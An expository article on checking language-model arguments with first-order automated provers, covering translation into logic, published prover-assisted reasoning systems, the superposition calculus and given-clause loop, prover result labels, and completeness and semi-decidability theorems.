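# Using first-order automated provers to check the reasoning of language models

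## What does it mean to check a model's argument with a first-order prover?

A first-order prover is a program that takes premises and a conclusion, written in first-order logic, and searches for a proof that the conclusion follows. Vampire, E and the older Prover9 are well-known examples. Mathematicians used such programs long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) describes how the prover EQP settled whether all Robbins algebras are Boolean, an open question that Alfred Tarski and his students had worked on without success.

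Since 2023, researchers have also used provers to check arguments that large language models write in ordinary English. Provers are very dependable, but they cannot read English, so the argument must first be translated into formulas. In practice, a language model nearly always does this translation, and it is much less dependable than the prover.

### Formulas, interpretations and entailment

First-order logic describes objects, their properties and their relations. A constant names a single object. A predicate stands for a property, such as "is a paper", or a relation, such as "is taller than". A function symbol maps one object to another, as "the corresponding author of" maps a paper to a person. Formulas can also contain the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"), and connectives such as → ("if ... then") and ¬ ("not").

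Suppose a language model has concluded that someone called Ada belongs to a certain research lab, and has given its reasons. The argument and a translation of it look like this, with *d* as the name of draft 7:

| | English | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Every paper's corresponding author is a member of the lab. | ∀x(Paper(x) → Member(author(x))) |
| Premise | Draft 7 is a paper. | Paper(d) |
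| Premise | Draft 7's corresponding author is Ada. | author(d) = ada |
| Conclusion | Ada is a member of the lab. | Member(ada) |

These formulas are strings of symbols, and an interpretation gives them meaning. It specifies a collection of objects, the object each constant names, which objects each predicate is true of, and the values of each function symbol. Every formula in the table is then either true or false. An argument is valid if its premises *entail* its conclusion, meaning that the conclusion is true in every interpretation that makes all the premises true.

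The argument about Ada is valid, but it would be invalid without the premise Paper(d). A single counterexample is enough to show that the other two premises do not entail the conclusion. One is a world that contains only draft 7 and Ada, where nothing is a paper or a member and the author function always returns Ada. The first premise holds in this world because nothing is a paper, the third also holds, and the conclusion is false.

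Nobody can inspect infinitely many interpretations, so a prover instead uses rules to derive formulas from other formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the two theorems that connect such rules with entailment. Soundness means that the rules derive only what the premises entail, and completeness means that they can derive all of it. Soundness matters more for a checker, because an unsound prover could certify a false conclusion from true premises, while an incomplete one misses some valid arguments. Many provers work indirectly by adding the negation of the conclusion, here ¬Member(ada), to the premises and searching for a contradiction, which in this case they find within a few steps.

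Contradictory premises entail every conclusion under this definition of entailment, because no interpretation makes all the premises true, and so none makes them true and the conclusion false. If "Ada is not a member" is added to the three premises, a prover can prove that Ada is a member, that she is not a member, and that draft 7 is not a paper. This happens in practice. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had two language models try to prove both a conclusion and its negation for problems in FOLIO, a collection of logic puzzles written by human experts. Some problems yielded both proofs, and for seven of them the cause was a contradiction in the puzzle's own premises. A checker that never tests the premises for consistency would have passed any answer to those seven.

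### From text to verdict

To check an argument, a system translates the text into formulas, queries the prover, and reports a verdict. The prover may find a proof, establish that none exists, or run out of time or memory. Systems that give a three-way answer run the prover on the conclusion and then on its negation. A proof of the conclusion gives "True", a proof of the negation gives "False", and anything else counts as "Uncertain". The "Uncertain" label therefore doesn't distinguish cases where the premises leave the question open from cases where the prover ran out of time or memory.

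How much a verdict of "True" is worth depends on three separate things.

The prover must be sound, meaning that the premises must entail whatever it reports as proved. This requirement concerns only the formulas. It also applies to the particular program used, since a proof that the inference rules are sound does not rule out bugs in the code that implements them.

*The translation must be faithful.* The formulas must mean what the text means, under a reading its author could have intended. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise. Given an intended meaning for each symbol and any background axioms, the formula must hold exactly when the sentence is true. The intended meanings have to come from outside the formulas, because names like "Paper" and "Member" are hints for human readers and don't affect the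 proof. To a prover, the argument about Ada is the same problem as deriving Q(b) from ∀x(P(x) → Q(f(x))), P(a) and f(a) = b, whatever the symbols stand for.

Small translation errors can make a bad argument pass or a good one fail. Kim and colleagues list the common errors, and two of them apply to the example. If the translator drops the condition in the first premise and writes ∀x Member(author(x)), the proof succeeds whether or not draft 7 is a paper. The verdict is right for Ada but may be wrong for the author of the next document. If the translator reverses the arrow and writes ∀x(Member(author(x)) → Paper(x)), the proof fails even though the original argument is good.

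Even the translation in the table makes assumptions that are easy to overlook. A function symbol has exactly one value for every object, so the formulas rule out papers with two corresponding authors and imply that draft 7's author has a corresponding author herself. The second consequence is harmless here, but the first would matter in a lab where papers often have several corresponding authors, and a relation between papers and people would work better there. A sentence can have several acceptable translations that allow different inferences later. Brunello and colleagues give three for "Every student passed some exam", one of which turns "passed some exam" into a single predicate and so can't represent which exam a student passed. The measured rates at which language models choose bad translations are not negligible.

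A prover does not check whether the premises are true. Suppose the lab once published a paper whose corresponding author was a visitor. The first premise is then false, and Ada may or may not be a member, but the argument is still valid. A verdict of "True" therefore means only that the conclusion is true if the premises are. Ada may also be a member even if the model's argument for it is invalid.

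### Three uses of a prover

In the earliest systems, the prover answered the question in the model's place. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to translate a logic puzzle into symbols, passed the result to a solver suited to the type of puzzle (Prover9 for first-order problems), and turned the output back into an answer. Pan and colleagues compared this with asking the model directly and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Across three models and five sets of puzzles, accuracy rose by an average of 39.2% over direct answers and 18.4% over chain-of-thought. These are relative gains, so the differences in percentage points are smaller. With GPT-4, accuracy on FOLIO rose from 70.6% with chain-of-thought to 78.9%, but on PrOntoQA, a set of machine-generated puzzles, it fell from 98.8% to 83.2%. Pan and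 colleagues noted that the solver's guarantee holds only if the model has translated the puzzle correctly.

A few months later, *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used Prover9 throughout. It drew ten translations of each problem from the model, ran the prover on each, discarded those with syntax errors and took a majority vote of the rest. On ProofWriter, another machine-generated set, GPT-4 scored 98.3% with the prover, and its chain-of-thought score was 26% lower. On FOLIO, whose sentences are closer to real English, the prover gave GPT-4 no advantage. It scored 72.5% with the prover and 75.3% with chain-of-thought, and chance could easily explain the difference.

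In a control condition of the LINC study, Olausson and colleagues had the models write the formulas as before and then judge the conclusion themselves, without the prover. This improved accuracy little or not at all, so the gain on ProofWriter came from the proof search rather than from restating the problem in logic. However, both studies scored final answers, and a correct answer does not show that the translation was correct, because faulty formulas can lead to the correct label by luck.

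That first use now matters much less on the standard puzzles, because the models have become good at them. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) repeated the comparison with models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, allowing one attempt per problem. For the strongest models, a solver typically added less than one percentage point. A gap reappeared on artificial problems that needed 14 to 17 steps of inference, where systems with a solver retained 76.7% of their accuracy and chain-of-thought retained 62.2%. These problems use simple if-then rules that suit a solver, and the gap probably opens at a different depth for newer models. It still makes sense that a solver helps more on longer problems, because a longer chain gives a model more chances to make a mistake, while the translator has the same kind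 of sentence to translate however long the chain becomes.

In a different use, the model answers the question itself and the prover checks the reasoning it wrote. *VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step of a chain of thought into logic and tests whether it follows from the premises and earlier steps. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test while the model is still writing, and has it try again when a step scores too low. The paper checks the steps as well as the answer because models often reach correct conclusions through faulty steps, which is of little use to a lawyer or scientist who has to rely on the reasoning. In the paper's tests, Gemini 2.5 answered 79% of FOLIO problems correctly, but about three quarters of its steps failed the solver's check. This failure rate overstates the amount of bad reasoning, since a step can also fail because the translation was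 wrong or the solver could not decide.

The remaining use is in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn more reward, which in reasoning tasks is usually given for a correct final answer. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates*, trained a small model this way on hard logic problems. It gave the right answer 91% of the time, but a right answer with valid reasoning only 22% of the time. They then gave full reward only if the answer was right and every step passed a formal check, and a reward of 0.3 for a right answer with unchecked steps. Accuracy stayed about the same (93%), and the share with valid reasoning rose to 76%.

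That experiment's results are limited because another language model judged which reasoning was valid, and because the problems came with ready-made formal versions, so the premises hardly needed translating. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, starts from problems in English and rewards proofs that pass the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks complete proofs instead of searching for them. The model has to argue for "true", "false" and "unknown" separately, and the argument for "unknown" earns no reward for verification, because there is no proof for Lean to check.

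### Why an outside checker appeals

People who supervise AI systems have particular reason to want a prover's verdict, since a human reader or a second language model may accept a bad argument because it is fluent and confident. A prover receives only formulas, so a hesitant version of the argument about Ada and a polished one get the same verdict if they translate into the same formulas. But the translator still reads the prose, and a language model doing the translation could add a missing premise because the text makes the conclusion sound obvious.

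The most ambitious proposal goes well beyond checking single arguments. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, ideally a formal proof. This requires a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects, and a *verifier*, which certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. People would therefore need to understand the checker but not the AI system or the proof, even if the system were more capable than they are. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this work as a research area under the name "guaranteed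 safety by design".

The scheme's guarantee depends on much the same things as a verdict about Ada. The verifier has to be sound, the specification has to capture what people mean by safety, and the world model has to be true or nearly true. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the last two are difficult, but reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least has them written down. They also show how uncertainty about the world model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a proof of safety over those steps warrants a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

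The translation problem also applies to the specification, where it is harder. "Member of the lab" has a fairly clear meaning, but a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a formal definition of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that the word has disputed edge cases. They expect progress first on narrower problems, such as proving that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on formal verification for AI agents, found that automatic translation into formal languages usually gets the syntax right but often gets the meaning wrong, so verification that relies on it "risks false assurance". The only approach the survey found in production use was runtime monitoring, which checks an agent's actions as they happen and provides guarantees for at most the next few steps.

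## How does a superposition prover decide that a conclusion follows?

Vampire, E and most other strong first-order provers work by refutation, which means they negate the conclusion and search for a contradiction. A handful of premises can allow an unlimited number of inferences, nearly all of them useless. The strongest provers restrict the inferences they make by using the superposition calculus, a set of inference rules that Leo Bachmair and Harald Ganzinger developed in the early 1990s.

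### Turning formulas into clauses

Most provers accept a notation that comes from TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a library of test problems. Mesnard, Marianne and Payet (2026), in *Automated Theorem Proving for Prolog Verification*, describe its basics. Each formula has a name and a role, which is "axiom" for a premise and "conjecture" for the conclusion. Keyboard characters stand in for the logical symbols, with `!` for ∀ and `?` for ∃. The argument about Ada looks like this:

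```
fof(rule,   axiom,      ![X] : (paper(X) => member(author(X)))).
fof(draft,  axiom,      paper(d)).
fof(writer, axiom,      author(d) = ada).
fof(claim,  conjecture, member(ada)).
```

The prover negates the conjecture and converts everything into clauses. A *literal* is a simple statement or its negation, such as Paper(d) or ¬Paper(d), and a *clause* is one or more literals joined by "or". A clause holds for all values of its variables, so it needs no quantifiers. "If A then B" becomes "not A, or B", and the argument becomes four clauses:

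| | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬Paper(x) ∨ Member(author(x)) | first premise |
| 2 | Paper(d) | second premise |
| 3 | author(d) = ada | third premise |
| 4 | ¬Member(ada) | negated conclusion |

Formulas with "there exists" need an extra step called Skolemization, after the logician Thoralf Skolem. For example, "every paper has a reviewer" is written ∀x(Paper(x) → ∃y Reviews(y, x)). The prover invents a function symbol, say rev, that maps each paper to one of its reviewers, and writes ¬Paper(x) ∨ Reviews(rev(x), x). The symbol rev takes x as an argument because different papers may have different reviewers. If the "there exists" is not inside a "for all", a new constant is enough. The symbol has to be new because reusing *ada* would add the assumption that Ada reviews every paper. The resulting clauses are contradictory exactly when the original formulas are, which is all a refutation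 needs, even though the clauses and the formulas are not equivalent.

### The rules

The rules rely on *unification*, which finds values for variables that make two terms identical. The terms author(x) and author(d) unify by replacing x with d. The constants d and ada do not unify, because unification can only replace variables. The *most general unifier*, written θ below, restricts the variables no more than is needed to make the terms identical.

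*Getting Saturated with Induction* (2024) gives the rules in roughly the form that Vampire uses. C and D stand for any other literals in the clauses, L[l′] is a literal containing the term l′, and ⪰ means "at least as large as" in an ordering of terms.

| Rule | From | Derive | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | l = r ∨ C and L[l′] ∨ D | (L[r] ∨ C ∨ D)θ | θ unifies l and l′; l′ is not a variable; not rθ ⪰ lθ |
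| Equality resolution | s ≠ t ∨ C | Cθ | θ unifies s and t |
| Equality factoring | s = t ∨ s′ = t′ ∨ C | (s = t ∨ t ≠ t′ ∨ C)θ | θ unifies s and s′; not tθ ⪰ sθ; not t′θ ⪰ tθ |

Superposition replaces equals by equals inside another clause. If the literal being rewritten is an equation or an inequation, a further condition stops the prover from rewriting its smaller side. Equality resolution removes a literal that can't be true because it denies that something equals itself. Equality factoring applies to clauses with two equations as alternatives. For example, if draft 7's corresponding author is Ada or Bo, the rule derives that either the author is Ada, or Ada and Bo are different people.

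Older provers were built around a different rule, resolution. From A ∨ C and ¬A′ ∨ D, where θ unifies A and A′, it derives (C ∨ D)θ. This is a special case of the rules above if the prover treats every statement as an equation. Member(ada) becomes Member(ada) = ⊤, where ⊤ stands for "true" and is the smallest term, and ¬Member(ada) becomes Member(ada) ≠ ⊤. Superposition with the first turns the second into ⊤ ≠ ⊤, and equality resolution deletes that literal. This leaves the *empty clause*, an "or" with no alternatives, which is false in every interpretation. E works this way, according to its developer Stephan Schulz's description in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026). Vampire has a separate resolution rule, which combines these two steps into one.

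### Keeping the search small

The rules would be sound without most of their conditions. *Selecting the Selection* (2016) explains that the conditions keep the set of clauses from growing too fast. Without an ordering, for example, a prover could use clause 3 backwards to turn ¬Member(ada) into ¬Member(author(d)), then make a longer copy of every other clause that mentions Ada.

The ordering is meant to make the prover replace larger terms with smaller ones. In the Knuth-Bendix ordering, which Vampire uses by default, each symbol has a weight and the heavier term is usually larger, with further rules for ties and variables. If every symbol weighs 1, author(d) weighs 2 and ada weighs 1, so the prover uses clause 3 only to replace author(d) with ada. A suitable ordering must not allow an infinite sequence of ever smaller terms. The larger of two terms must also stay larger when the same substitution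 is applied to both, or when both are put in the same place inside a larger term. Some equations, such as meet(x, y) = meet(y, x), have no side that is larger for all x and y, so the condition in the table requires only that the replacement not be at least as large as the original.

Provers also restrict which literals in a clause can be used in inferences. A *selection function* may select a negative literal, and the prover then ignores the clause's other literals until an inference has removed the selected one. If the function selects none, the prover uses only the largest literals. *Coming to Terms with Quantified Reasoning* (2016) calls a selection function well-behaved if it always selects either a negative literal or all the largest ones. With such a function, the calculus is sound and refutationally complete.

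The prover also reduces its work by deleting clauses. If it has Member(ada), it can delete Member(ada) ∨ Paper(ada), which is weaker. Likewise, if it had Member(x), it could delete Member(author(d)). This kind of deletion is called *subsumption*. The prover can also use an equation to simplify a clause and then discard the original, whereas an ordinary superposition step keeps both. Deleting a clause is safe when smaller clauses that the prover keeps entail it. Deletion matters a great deal on hard problems, because every clause that stays can combine with every later one.

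### The given-clause loop

A prover divides its clauses into an active set, whose members it has already combined with each other, and a passive set of clauses that are waiting. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a clause from the passive set. This is the *given clause*.
2. Simplify it with the active clauses, and drop it if it has become redundant.
3. If it is the empty clause, stop and report a proof.
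4. Use it to simplify the active clauses, and return any that change to the passive set.
5. Add it to the active set, apply every permitted rule between it and the active clauses, and put the results in the passive set.

If the passive set becomes empty, the clauses are *saturated*, meaning that every inference the rules allow produces a clause that is redundant or already present. E uses this version, called the DISCOUNT loop. Vampire offers both this and the Otter loop, which also uses passive clauses for simplification.

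Suppose a prover takes the lightest clause first and selects the negative literal in clause 1. The proof that Ada is a member then runs as follows.

| Given clause | Result |
|---|---|
| 2: Paper(d) | The active set is empty, so there is nothing to combine. |
| 4: ¬Member(ada) | No rule applies. |
| 3: author(d) = ada | No rule applies, since author(d) occurs in neither active clause. |
| 1: ¬Paper(x) ∨ Member(author(x)) | Resolution with clause 2 sets x to d and gives clause 5, Member(author(d)). |
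| 5: Member(author(d)) | Clause 3 rewrites author(d) to ada, so clause 6, Member(ada), replaces clause 5. Resolution with clause 4 gives the empty clause. |

On its next pass the prover takes the empty clause and stops. If it had selected no literal in clause 1, it would have had to use the larger literal, Member(author(x)), first. Superposition with clause 3 would then have given ¬Paper(d) ∨ Member(ada), and two resolution steps would have finished the proof.

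This search had only one possible inference at each point, but a hard problem can produce millions of clauses. The choice of given clause then determines whether the prover finishes in a second or never. Provers typically pick a light clause most of the time, because light clauses are closer to the empty clause, and occasionally pick the oldest waiting clause, so that no clause waits forever. E can also favour clauses that share symbols with the conclusion.

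No single combination of ordering, selection function and clause preferences works best on every problem, so provers try many. Schulz has tested about 1,615 such strategies for E and included 420 of them in the prover. E sorts a problem into a class by simple features, such as the number of clauses and whether it contains equations, and runs a schedule of strategies that worked on similar problems. Oscar Contreras's prover Drodi learns from earlier proofs which clauses to prefer. A bad prediction wastes time but can't make the prover accept an invalid inference, because the inference rules stay the same.

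Vampire, first completed by Andrei Voronkov in 1993 and now developed by a team led from TU Wien, adds a technique called AVATAR. Some clauses, such as ¬Paper(x) ∨ Member(ada), have parts that share no variables. AVATAR uses a propositional logic solver to select which part to assume, and the main loop then works with that shorter clause. If the assumption leads to a contradiction, the solver must make a different selection. Vampire can also switch from looking for a proof to looking for a counterexample.

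### When "every paper" becomes "some paper"

The loop behaves quite differently after a small translation error. Suo and Emami (2026) point out that swapping "every" for "some" corrupts every inference that follows. Suppose the translator writes the first premise about Ada as ∃x(Paper(x) ∧ Member(author(x))), "some paper's corresponding author is a member". Skolemization introduces a new constant *c* for that paper, and two clauses take the place of clause 1:

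- Paper(c)
- Member(author(c))
- Paper(d)
- author(d) = ada
- ¬Member(ada)

Now clause 3 can rewrite author(d) but not author(c), because c and d are different constants. Member(author(c)) doesn't unify with Member(ada) either. The loop goes through all five clauses, derives nothing and stops with a saturated set.

Because the calculus is refutationally complete, a saturated set without the empty clause has a model, an interpretation in which all the set's clauses are true. Here that model is a counterexample to the argument. For example, Bo could be a lab member and the corresponding author of another paper, while Ada, the author of draft 7, is only visiting the lab. The smallest counterexample has just two objects, one of which is both Ada and draft 7, since no premise rules out a person being a paper.

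The prover's answer is correct for the formulas but wrong for the English argument. A translator that keeps the arrow and writes ∃x(Paper(x) → Member(author(x))) makes the premise weaker still, because anything that isn't a paper makes it true. Weakening a premise can only remove proofs, but strengthening one can add them. Suo and Emami give the example of the FOLIO sentence "Holding companies hold several companies", translated to mean that every holding company holds *every* company. A prover could then show that a particular holding company owns a particular firm, which does not follow from the text. These effects are reversed for the conclusion, because a weaker conclusion is easier to prove.

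### What the prover reports

Provers label their results with a standard vocabulary, the SZS ontology, so that other software can read them. For checking arguments, these are the labels that matter:

| SZS status | What happened | Meaning for the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The prover found a contradiction between the premises and the negated conclusion. | The conclusion follows. |
| ContradictoryAxioms | The prover found a contradiction in the premises alone. | The conclusion follows, but so does everything else. |
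| CounterSatisfiable | The prover found a countermodel, or saturated the clauses with a complete strategy. | The conclusion does not follow. |
| Timeout | The prover reached its time limit. | No verdict. |
| Unknown, GaveUp | The prover stopped for some other reason. | No verdict. |

A "Theorem" result does not guarantee that the premises are consistent. If they contradict each other, as in some FOLIO puzzles, the prover may still find a refutation that uses the negated conclusion and stop before it finds the contradiction in the premises. To rule this out, a checker has to run the prover on the premises alone. A "CounterSatisfiable" result does show that the premises are consistent, since a countermodel makes them all true at once.

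The proof is worth keeping because it shows which premises the prover used. Sutcliffe's rules for the provers' annual competition require a proof to start from formulas in the problem and each step to list exactly the formulas it used. The proof about Ada uses all three premises. If the translator had dropped the condition and written ∀x Member(author(x)), the prover would have reached the contradiction without Paper(d). The unused premise would give a human reviewer a good place to look for a translation error, though it wouldn't prove there was one, since people often state premises they don't need.

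A prover can reach the result "CounterSatisfiable" in two ways. One is saturation, in which it runs out of new inferences without finding a contradiction. The other is finite model building, in which the program tries a world with one object, then two, and so on, and turns each attempt into a propositional problem. *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (Janota, 2025) tested Vampire on about 22 million possible implications between algebraic laws. Vampire proved all the implications that hold and refuted the vast majority of those that do not. Some failures are to be expected, because some false implications have only infinite counterexamples, which a search through finite worlds cannot find.

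An empty passive set is often no evidence that the conclusion fails to follow. To save time, many strategies forbid some inferences or leave out premises that look irrelevant, so they can run out of clauses even when a proof exists. TPTP (2026) published the log of a Vampire run in which one strategy after another ended within a few hundredths of a second with the message "Refutation not found, incomplete strategy". Vampire correctly treated these as failures and moved on to the next strategy. The documentation for Prover9, which Logic-LM and LINC use, also warns that a counterexample may not exist when the prover stops without a proof. To establish that the premises neither prove nor disprove a conclusion, a checker must get "CounterSatisfiable" for both the conclusion and its negation.

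It is hard to predict from the English version of a problem whether a prover will time out. Mesnard and colleagues used E and Vampire to check about 400 properties of Prolog programs. Given two simpler facts, Vampire proved in a fraction of a second that addition is commutative, but it had taken about a minute to prove one of those facts.

### SMT solvers

Many checkers described as first-order instead use an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, most often Z3. Suo and Emami note that Brunello and colleagues' test of whether two formulas are equivalent is an example. An SMT solver also looks for a contradiction, but it uses a propositional solver to choose which simple statements to treat as true, and specialised procedures to check whether those choices are consistent with arithmetic, equality or some other theory.

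These procedures deal with particular objects, so the solver has to turn general statements into particular ones. For the argument about Ada, it would substitute d for x in the first premise and get Paper(d) → Member(author(d)). The rest is simple reasoning about equality. A superposition prover can work with the general clause directly, using unification to find the instances it needs.

The usual way to choose instances is to look for terms already in the problem that match part of the general statement. This can fail even on short arguments. Suppose everyone trusts their own supervisor, ∀x Trusts(x, supervisor(x)), and Bo trusts nobody, ∀y ¬Trusts(bo, y). Resolution finds the contradiction in one step, with x as Bo and y as Bo's supervisor. Matching alone finds nothing, because the problem never mentions any particular person's supervisor. Z3 has a second method, which builds a tentative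 model and looks for instances that are false in it. This method handles easy cases like Bo's, but on some harder ones Z3 still returns "unknown", which a checker must not treat as "does not follow".

For much of what language models write, either a superposition prover or an SMT solver will do. Once the quantifiers are gone and only statements about named objects remain, as in the "some paper" version of Ada's argument, Z3 can decide whether the conclusion follows. A short puzzle with a few names, no functions and no nested quantifiers is almost as easy, since there are only finitely many instances to try. But an SMT solver is more useful when an argument contains numbers, such as a rule about papers with more than ten authors, because it has arithmetic built in. A superposition prover does better when an argument chains many general statements or applies functions to the results of other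 functions.

The division between first-order provers and SMT solvers is less strict than it used to be. The project page for Vampire described arithmetic problems as typically the domain of SMT solvers, but Vampire now reasons about arithmetic too, and the version in the competition log is linked with the SMT solver Z3. Results depend a good deal on the choice of problems. In SMT-COMP's *AUFLIRA (Single Query Track)* (2025), a contest on 1,683 problems that combine quantifiers with arithmetic, the SMT solver cvc5 solved 1,575 within 20 minutes each, and the first-order prover iProver solved 1,433. Vampire beat cvc5 on the arithmetic problems in that year's competition for first-order provers.

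### How strong current provers are

That competition is the CADE ATP System Competition (CASC), which Sutcliffe has run for three decades. The latest took place in Lisbon on 27 July 2026, with 23 systems in four divisions: first-order theorems, first-order non-theorems, problems made only of equations, and theorems in higher-order logic, which can also quantify over properties. The rules allow each system at least 120 seconds per problem, and the limit in the published Vampire log was 180 seconds. Vampire won every division, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). In 2025 it had become the first system to win all eight divisions then offered, according to CIIRC CTU's *The Vampire theorem prover dominates all eight categories at the world championship* (2025).

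The 2025 results from TPTP give an idea of the margins. A dash means that the system did not enter.

| Division (2025) | Problems | Vampire 5.0 | E 3.3.0 | cvc5 1.3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order theorems | 500 | 455 | 364 | 290 |
| Theorems with arithmetic | 150 | 131 | – | 108 |
| Non-theorems | 150 | 110 | – | 56 |
| Equations only | 300 | 263 | 222 | – |
| Problems from a proof assistant | 1,000 | 434 | 429 | 294 |

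Prover9 solved 119 of the 500 first-order theorems. The organisers enter the same 2009 version every year for comparison. The early experiments with language models used Prover9, so they relied on a tool far behind the best available. This probably made little difference on puzzles as small as FOLIO's, but it would matter more for an argument that draws on hundreds of background facts.

In the last row, from Isabelle's hammer, E came within five problems of Vampire and solved 36 that no other system did. A checker that can run two provers can therefore solve problems that the stronger one alone would miss.

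The organisers normally exclude problems that most provers solve and those that none has solved, and they favour problems that entrants have not seen before, so these percentages do not measure how often provers succeed on ordinary arguments. Vampire averaged under seven seconds on the first-order theorems it proved. Sutcliffe notes that provers find most of their solutions quickly and very few slowly, so running a checker ten times as long is unlikely to prove ten times as much.

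The formulas in published tests of language models are usually much easier. Suo and Emami used Vampire to compare translations of FOLIO sentences with correct versions, with a five-second limit per query. Vampire never ran out of time in 14,293 queries on one set of deliberately damaged translations. Scoring a translation took several queries and 67 milliseconds on a single processor core. But each query concerned a single sentence, and a whole argument gives the prover more clauses to combine.

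## What do completeness theorems guarantee, and what do they leave open?

In 1929 Kurt Gödel proved that first-order logic has a complete set of inference rules, so whenever premises entail a conclusion, a finite proof leads from one to the other. This is surprising because entailment concerns every interpretation, including infinite ones. But the theorem doesn't limit how long a program may have to search for a proof, so a long search that finds none doesn't show that the argument is invalid.

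### Why a saturated set has a model

Superposition has its own completeness theorem: a saturated set of clauses has a model if it does not contain the empty clause. A set is saturated if every inference from it is redundant, so it need not contain everything the rules could produce. For clauses without variables, *A Modular Formalization of Superposition in Isabelle/HOL* (Desharnais, Toth and colleagues, 2024) defines an inference as redundant if its conclusion follows from clauses in the set that are smaller than its largest premise.

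Waldmann's *A Modular Completeness Proof for the Superposition Calculus* proves the theorem by building the model. The construction replaces each clause with all its variable-free instances and goes through these from smallest to largest. At the start, different terms name different objects and no predicate is true of anything. If a clause is already true, the construction moves on. If not, it tries to make the clause's largest equation true by adding a rule that rewrites the larger side to the smaller, without making any earlier clause false. (As before, Member(ada) counts as the equation Member(ada) = ⊤.) In the finished model, two terms name the same object if the rules reduce them to the same term.

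In the mistranslated argument about Ada, "every paper" became "some paper", and the clauses were Paper(c), Member(author(c)), Paper(d), author(d) = ada and ¬Member(ada). The construction makes Paper(c) and Paper(d) true and adds a rule that rewrites author(d) to ada. It adds nothing for ¬Member(ada), which is already true because nothing has made Ada a member. Last, it makes the heaviest clause, Member(author(c)), true. No rule rewrites author(c) to ada, so they are different people, one a member and one not, and the argument has a countermodel. This model is infinite because author(ada), author(author(ada)) and so on are all different objects, although two objects would be enough for a countermodel.

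With the correct translation, the construction gets stuck if the prover has not yet made any inferences. It makes Paper(d) true, rewrites author(d) to ada and keeps Member(ada) false. Then it reaches ¬Paper(d) ∨ Member(author(d)), an instance of the first premise. This clause is false so far, and making it true would require making Member(ada) true, which would contradict the earlier clause ¬Member(ada). But the rules allow superposition with author(d) = ada, which gives ¬Paper(d) ∨ Member(ada). That conclusion is false in the model built so far, while all the smaller clauses are true, so the smaller clauses do not entail it. The inference is therefore not redundant, and the set was not saturated.

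Waldmann shows that the same thing happens wherever the construction cannot continue. If a saturated set does not contain the empty clause, the construction always finishes.

A prover works with general clauses rather than their instances, so the proof also has to show that inferences between general clauses cover every inference that matters between their instances. Desharnais and colleagues checked the whole argument in the proof assistant Isabelle. They found one mistake, which was easy to repair, and one unnecessary assumption.

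### Why the search must be fair

Many searches never finish, so the theorem about saturated sets would be of little use if it applied only to those that do. Suppose the premises state that Ada is a member and that every member's supervisor is a member. They also state both that draft 7 is a paper and that it is not. A prover that always picks its newest clause could derive that Ada's supervisor is a member, then that the supervisor's supervisor is, and so on forever, without ever comparing the two statements about draft 7.

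A *fair* search rules this out. In a fair search, every inference between clauses that the prover keeps eventually becomes redundant, at the latest when the prover carries it out. Provers usually ensure fairness by picking the oldest waiting clause from time to time.

Waldmann, Tourret and colleagues show in *A Comprehensive Framework for Saturation Theorem Proving* how fairness extends the theorem to endless searches. They consider the set of clauses that enter the search at some point and then stay for good. If the search is fair, this set is saturated, even if it is infinite. If the original clauses were contradictory, the set is contradictory too, because deleting redundant clauses never removes a contradiction. The set must then contain the empty clause, which the prover must have derived after finitely many steps, a guarantee called refutational completeness.

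The details of completeness proofs are easy to get wrong. Waldmann and colleagues report that an earlier team used Isabelle to check Bachmair and Ganzinger's handbook chapter on resolution and found quite a few mistakes, including one that undermined the completeness of the chapter's prover.

### Valid and invalid arguments are not symmetrical

A fair prover will eventually find a proof of any valid argument, given unlimited time and memory. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can also recognise every invalid one. Turing showed how to describe any computation in first-order premises that entail "this computation halts" exactly when it does halt. A program that could sort all arguments into valid and invalid could therefore determine which computations halt, which Turing had already shown to be impossible. First-order validity is therefore called *semi-decidable*,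 meaning that no procedure that confirms every valid argument also stops on every invalid one.

It follows that there is no computable bound on the time it may take to find a proof. If there were such a bound, a prover could search for that long and, if it found no proof, declare the argument invalid. Church and Turing proved that no program can decide the validity of every first-order argument.

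A timeout therefore doesn't establish invalidity as a countermodel does, because the prover might have found a proof a second after the limit. How strongly a timeout suggests invalidity depends on the prover, the problems and the limit. In Janota's experiment with 22 million implications between algebraic laws, Vampire first made two short attempts, one to find a finite countermodel and one to find a proof, each limited to 500 million processor instructions. These left 19,818 implications undecided. A further minute of model finding on each refuted 16,302 of them. Of the 3,516 that remained, 2,390 were valid, and Vampire proved them when given ten minutes for each, so a checker that had treated all 3,516 as invalid would have been wrong about two thirds of the time.

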